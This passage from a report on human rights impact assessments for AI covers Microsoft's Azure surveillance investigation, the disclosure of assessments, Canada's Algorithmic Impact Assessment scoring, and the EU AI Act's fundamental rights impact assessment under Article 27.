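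In this investigation, lawyers examined whether a customer had broken Microsoft's rules. An HRIA would also have examined how the surveillance affected the people whose calls the unit recorded, how severe the harm was, and whether Microsoft owed anyone a remedy. Microsoft doesn't mention interviewing Palestinians for the investigation, and it doesn't say whether it thinks it contributed to any harm or was only directly linked to it.

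The case provides mixed evidence about Microsoft's due diligence. Once the company had evidence, it acted within weeks against an important customer, without needing to hear any recordings. But it investigated only after a newspaper report, even though its own records supported that report. Investors had raised doubts earlier. According to *Risky Business*, a briefing for Microsoft's investors, 59 shareholders filed a proposal on 1 July 2025 asking the company to report on whether its due diligence was effective, including for military customers.

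Interviewees also raised warnings during the Foley Hoag assessment. Some pointed to reports that Israeli law enforcement was using Azure, and others feared that foreign governments would use Microsoft's military products to commit atrocities. Foley Hoag's recommendations included a further study of military customers, which could have covered Israel's defence ministry, although adding the US military to the original assessment would not have done so.

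The outcome also complicates an argument Foley Hoag made for keeping police customers. Foley Hoag reasoned that if Microsoft withdrew, a less scrupulous supplier might replace it, whereas Microsoft could promote better practice by staying. According to press reports, the Israeli ministry did plan to move its data to a competing cloud provider, so the Palestinians concerned may be no better off even though Microsoft no longer stores the recordings. But Microsoft's presence had not prevented the alleged surveillance, and it still supplies the ministry with other services, including cloud computing and translation.

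In June 2026 Microsoft set out five areas for improvement. It is changing its reviews before signing national security contracts, and looking at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. It will periodically review how its rules apply as projects and conflicts change, and give employees clearer guidance on those rules. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new section of its internal complaints portal. These measures address a real weakness, since a customer's use of cloud storage can change completely after it signs the contract. However, Microsoft mixes Covington's suggestions with its own ideas and does not publish a list of what the lawyers proposed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected any of their advice.

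### What outsiders can check

BSR wrote in February 2025 that no company had fully published a standalone human rights assessment of AI. The Foley Hoag report, which Microsoft hosts online, may be an exception, depending on what counts as an assessment of AI. It runs to about 50 pages and covers AI services, but most of it concerns cloud platforms and police databases, and Foley Hoag did not test any AI model. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* is public, but it covers a whole industry, including the suppliers of training data, rather than one company's product.

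Other assessments have appeared only in summary. In 2019 Google published an executive summary of BSR's assessment of its celebrity recognition tool, which identifies famous people in images and video. Someone could use such a tool to track activists or private individuals. Google restricted it to media and entertainment companies and other approved partners. An assessment before launch can influence this kind of decision because nobody depends on the product yet. Without the full study, though, readers cannot tell which risks BSR thought would remain.

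Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) describes the company's most recent assessment of AI, which covered its development and deployment of generative AI. Microsoft commissioned the study in 2024 and published an executive summary of it. The company says that this study and a broader one of its whole business confirmed that its policies address its most salient risks, and helped it see where to strengthen governance, training and consultation. Almost any large company could say this about almost any assessment. More interestingly, Microsoft calls an earlier study, from 2018, foundational to the responsible AI programme it set up a year later. To check that, an outsider would need to compare the assessors' recommendations with what Microsoft built.

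Critics also object that the company pays the assessor and decides what to assess. Foley Hoag says it kept its independence over research, interviews and content, and nothing in its report contradicts this. But the assessor's independence matters less if the company has already excluded the most sensitive customers. A consultancy that hopes for more work also has a reason to phrase its criticism gently. Few governments or charities, however, are likely to fund a year's study of one company's products. A reasonable remedy would be to let the shareholders or civil society groups who asked for an assessment help set its scope. In Microsoft's case, the scope would then probably have included the US military.

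Customer privacy is one good reason for companies to keep assessments private. If Microsoft could search a defence ministry's files whenever it had suspicions, it could do the same to a hospital or a newspaper. But the Azure case suggests that this reason has limits, because Microsoft learned enough from business records alone to act. Commercial confidentiality justifies removing prices and technical details from a report, but it doesn't explain why an independent assessor could not read a sample of contracts in private.

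Fear of lawsuits is another reason companies withhold findings. If an assessor wrote that a product had contributed to wrongful arrests, the people arrested could use the report in court. Lawyers directed both of Microsoft's reviews in 2025, which can help a company keep its findings out of litigation. This fear is understandable, but it means that victims are least likely to see the findings they most need.

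Companies can also argue that people speak more frankly when their comments will not be published. Foley Hoag dealt with this by keeping interviewees' comments anonymous while listing 19 organisations that agreed to be named. Civil society representatives and Microsoft executives told the firm that companies should disclose more about the results of due diligence. Publication could still make an assessor write more cautiously, but a company can ask for the most sensitive points to go in a confidential annex.

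Independent checks by someone with access to confidential material are a possible compromise. The Global Network Initiative already has assessors examine how its members protect privacy and free expression, and Microsoft's fifth such assessment was under way in late 2025. Microsoft quotes the assessor from its previous assessment as saying that respect for the Initiative's principles is "baked in" to its daily business. That may well be true, but Microsoft chose the quotation, and companies usually choose favorable ones.

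Follow-up is the easiest of these problems to fix. Open MIC asked Microsoft to publish a timetable for carrying out Foley Hoag's recommendations and to report on its progress. A table listing each recommendation, whether the company accepted it, and what it had done by a given date would reveal little about customers or trade secrets. It would also show whether Microsoft seriously considered the study of military customers that Foley Hoag suggested two years before the *Guardian*'s report.

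## How does it differ from algorithmic and fundamental rights impact assessments?

Shareholders had to press Microsoft to commission an assessment of its police products, because no law required one. By contrast, a Canadian government department that wants software to help decide who receives a benefit must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

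Algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a general term for reviews of an automated system's likely effects on society. Nonnecke and Dawson (2022) compare AIAs with HRIAs in *Human rights impact assessments for AI: analysis and recommendations*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now. They point out that "AIA" has no settled definition and that only some AIAs consider human rights. The EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use high-risk AI.

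| | HRIA | Canada's AIA | EU FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any company, usually by choice | Federal departments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| Trigger | Heightened risk, a launch or a major change | Software that makes or supports an administrative decision about someone | First use of a high-risk system |
| Yardstick | All internationally recognised human rights | Points for risks to rights, health, income and the environment, among others | Rights in the EU Charter |
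| Affected people | Assessor should consult them or credible substitutes | Department reports whom it consulted | Deployer describes them but need not consult them |
| Publication | Company decides how much | Results, before launch | Most public bodies publish a summary |
| Consequence of a bad result | Company should act, but the UN Guiding Principles carry no penalty | Stricter safeguards | Deployer plans safeguards and notifies a regulator |

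### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A system can receive up to 169 points for risk. Of these, 55 come from questions about data, 52 from questions about the decision's impact, and the rest from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system in Level I, meaning little or no impact. Level II goes up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV.

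A department can earn up to 77 points for safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of them, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, but if it earns 61, the score doesn't change.

The level matters because it determines what the department must do next. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these requirements in its April 2023 version:

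| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | As Level III |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
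| Explanation | General, published | Individual, if the department refuses a benefit | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the invented example, then, a single point for safeguards decides whether a person has to make the final decision.

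Adding up points also repeats the problem with the police software, where common but trivial errors offset a grave one. A system with the maximum score for its type of decision and its impact, but no points elsewhere, would score only 36%, which is Level II. A real system that dangerous would almost certainly score points for its data too, but a department using simple data could still have fewer safeguards than the harm warrants.

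Under another rule, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. An unknown risk is therefore scored as if it were low. In an HRIA, by contrast, an unanswered question is a reason to investigate. Expert reviewers might notice the gap, since under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* they should check the answers and confirm the level before going further. But Level I systems need no reviewer, so a department that underestimates a risk enough to stay at Level I can avoid the check that might have caught the mistake.

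Enforcement has been another weakness. Nonnecke and Dawson reported in 2022 that departments had published few AIAs since the rules came into force in 2020. The Treasury Board can impose any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows, but it has to be willing to use that power against other parts of the government.

In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed changes that would bring the process closer to an HRIA. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require departments to test whether a system might infringe human rights, monitor whether it complies with human rights obligations, record complaints, and give notice even for Level I systems.

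### A benefits system at the lowest level

Employment Insurance supports Canadians who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer recalculates the benefit. Officers do about 300,000 recalculations a year, and did over 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible, trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the cases in which the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the others.

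Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, released on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* in April 2024, puts the model in Level I with 30 points. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. Questions about data added 18 of the points, partly because the model uses personal information from several sources. The five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, income and the environment added one point each, because the department answered "little to no impact" to all of them.

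The published answers are still useful. They show that the model cannot produce reasons for its predictions, that the department consulted nobody outside the government, and that it did not analyse whether the data might disadvantage particular groups. They also describe safeguards, including random checks by staff and a way for claimants to challenge decisions. Few companies publish this much about a product, and a claimants' organisation could use the answers to ask for improvements.

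The reasons for the ratings are much weaker. The department justified its rating for rights with a paragraph about reducing officers' backlog, then used the same paragraph to justify its rating for equality and its view that any effects would be brief and reversible. A reviewer would probably have sent these answers back.

In an HRIA, an assessor would start with the right to social security and ask who might lose money. The department says the worst outcome is closing the case of someone owed a higher benefit. It also says the model identifies claims with no change with 90% accuracy, which could mean two things. If one in ten closed cases should have stayed open, closing 100,000 cases would produce 10,000 mistakes, some of which would leave people underpaid. If the model only misses one in ten of the cases it could have closed, officers would do some unnecessary work but claimants would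 lose nothing. The assessor would have to find out which is true, then check whether the errors fall more heavily on some people, such as those with several part-time jobs and complicated records.

The assessor would also talk to claimants. An officer will recalculate a benefit if a claimant asks about it, but at Level I the department did not have to tell people that software was involved. The model deals with terminated or dormant claims, so many affected people may no longer be in touch with the department. Interviews might show that the sums are small and few people mind, or that the department was wrong to answer that its clients, many of whom have recently lost their income, are not particularly vulnerable.

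### How to build human rights into an AIA

The benefits model fits Nonnecke and Dawson's main criticism of AIAs, which is that they tend to concentrate on easily measured properties of the system, such as bias in its data, and can miss later or indirect harms. For example, people who fear that a facial recognition system will misidentify them may stay away from a protest. An HRIA is more likely to cover this harm because the assessor also considers where the customer will use the system, whether the law there protects people, and whether the authorities or suppliers have a history of abuse.

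Nonnecke and Dawson also warn that developers will usually run AIAs themselves, since they know the technology best. This lets them influence what counts as a risk, and a developer that classifies its own product as low-risk may escape further scrutiny.

They nevertheless want to combine the technical tests of an AIA with human rights analysis rather than replace AIAs. The most useful of their seven recommendations is that people harmed by an AI system, or groups representing them, should be able to trigger an official investigation. They also want independent assessors to include human rights experts, and governments to help such experts take part in writing technical standards, for instance by paying for their travel.

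The main obstacle is cost. In Toronto, consultants did an HRIA of a planned "smart city" district before Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, had permission to build it. They assessed more than 50 proposed digital products and consulted local people and experts. The developer later abandoned the project, and nobody published the final report. Few organisations could afford this for every chatbot, so Nonnecke and Dawson suggest "light touch" HRIAs that vary with the risk and the stage of development. They don't specify what a light version could safely leave out.

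*Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments*, by the research institute Data & Society and ECNL, summarises two papers they wrote together in 2021. In one, they advised the Council of Europe that no standard process for AIAs yet made anyone truly accountable. In the other, they urged the EU to make HRIAs compulsory in the AI Act, arguing that nobody can judge how risky a system is without understanding its effects on human rights.

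The EU's AI Act reverses the order that Data & Society and ECNL prefer. It first lists high-risk uses, then requires some deployers to assess them. Assessing first is more logical, but it would require at least a brief assessment of every system. A list is quicker to apply, and companies know in advance what to expect, but a dangerous use missing from the list gets no assessment.

### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

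Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or set the terms of life and health insurance. It covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A police force that bought the invented face-matching tool would have to carry out a FRIA. The company that sold it would not, though the Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights. Most private employers that screen job applicants with AI are also outside Article 27, even though the Act classes such tools as high-risk.

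The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people this may affect, and what specific harm they may suffer. It also describes how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it if the facts change. It may reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment or of an assessment by the developer.

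The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval to go ahead. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database. Police and migration authorities are exempt from publishing theirs, so the public would learn least about the uses in which a mistake can lead to jail or deportation.

Compared with an HRIA, a FRIA's largest omission is consultation. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it. A deployer can also ignore the rest of the supply chain, such as the treatment of workers who labelled the training data, and need not work out whether it caused a harm, contributed to it or was only linked to it. But a FRIA improves on the scope of the data protection impact assessment, which Nonnecke and Dawson note depends on personal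 data and is mostly about individuals. Article 27 applies whether or not the system uses personal data, and explicitly mentions groups.

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 27 concerns only those systems, so it should apply from the same date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys a face-matching tool now may therefore have more than three years before it must assess the tool.

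The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. A good one would save small public bodies a lot of work. Canada's experience suggests that the template should require separate reasons for each rating, because deployers can otherwise paste the same paragraph under every question.

### Rating each right separately

Nonnecke and Dawson recommend drawing on an HRIA method for AI that the legal scholars Alessandro Mantelero and Samantha Esposito published in 2021. Mantelero and Esposito based the method on their analysis of more than 700 decisions and documents from data protection authorities in six countries. They found that the authorities already considered human rights other than privacy and data protection.

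In their method, the assessor rates each right separately. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with the proportion of people exposed to it. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. The assessor uses four levels for each and looks up the combined rating in a table. The assessor never adds ratings for different rights together, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk to liberty.

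BSR counts the number of people affected as part of severity. Under Mantelero and Esposito's method, by contrast, a wrongful arrest would stay in the highest severity category even if it happened to one person. The number of people affected still changes the combined rating, because low exposure reduces likelihood. An assessor should therefore look at the severity and likelihood ratings separately before relying on the combined one.

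*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts FRIA to EU-funded research. It traces impact assessment from the UN Guiding Principles to the AI Act and provides one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers of their proposals. It is expert advice, not official EU guidance. Mantelero explains that the EU's traditional ethics review did not focus specifically on fundamental rights, and gives the example of a companion robot that teaches children. Which values the robot should promote is an ethical question on which parents and teachers may disagree, but the children have rights to education and freedom of thought whatever the adults agree. Researchers are well placed to deal with such problems because they can still redesign the robot cheaply.

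The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which its AI committee adopted in November 2024. The assessor first studies the context to decide how thorough the assessment should be, then consults affected people, assesses the risks and plans how to reduce them. HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, so an assessor could record a gradual loss of trust in the news even if no individual's rights had been violated. It is not legally binding, and governments can use it or another method to help meet their obligations under the Council's treaty on AI.

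### One assessment or two?

The best reason to add human rights to existing AI reviews is scale, since a large company may change hundreds of products in a year. A review that engineers already complete can also use recent test results, and its findings reach the people who can fix the product before launch. A separate HRIA might arrive months later and go to a different department.

But a product review starts with the product, so it can miss dangers that come from the customer. Cloud storage for a hospital and for a military surveillance unit may be technically identical, so a review of the software would give both the same result. To find the difference, a reviewer has to ask who is buying the storage and what they have done before. Engineers are also poorly placed to interview people who fear the police, and they have little reason to try when the form has only one box for "consultation".

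It therefore makes sense to include a few human rights questions in every AI review and to carry out a separate HRIA when the answers are worrying. A single possible harm that is grave or irreversible should be enough to require an HRIA, whatever the total score, and so should a sale to a police force or an army. An unanswered question about a severe harm should count as a warning, which is the reverse of Canada's rule. The benefits model would then probably need only a comparison of error rates and a few conversations with claimants' organisations, while the face-matching tool would need a full HRIA.

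The weakness of this arrangement is that the company or department would still answer the first questions itself, and it has an interest in avoiding the longer study. Nonnecke and Dawson's proposal to let affected people trigger an investigation would help, but only if they know an AI system was involved.
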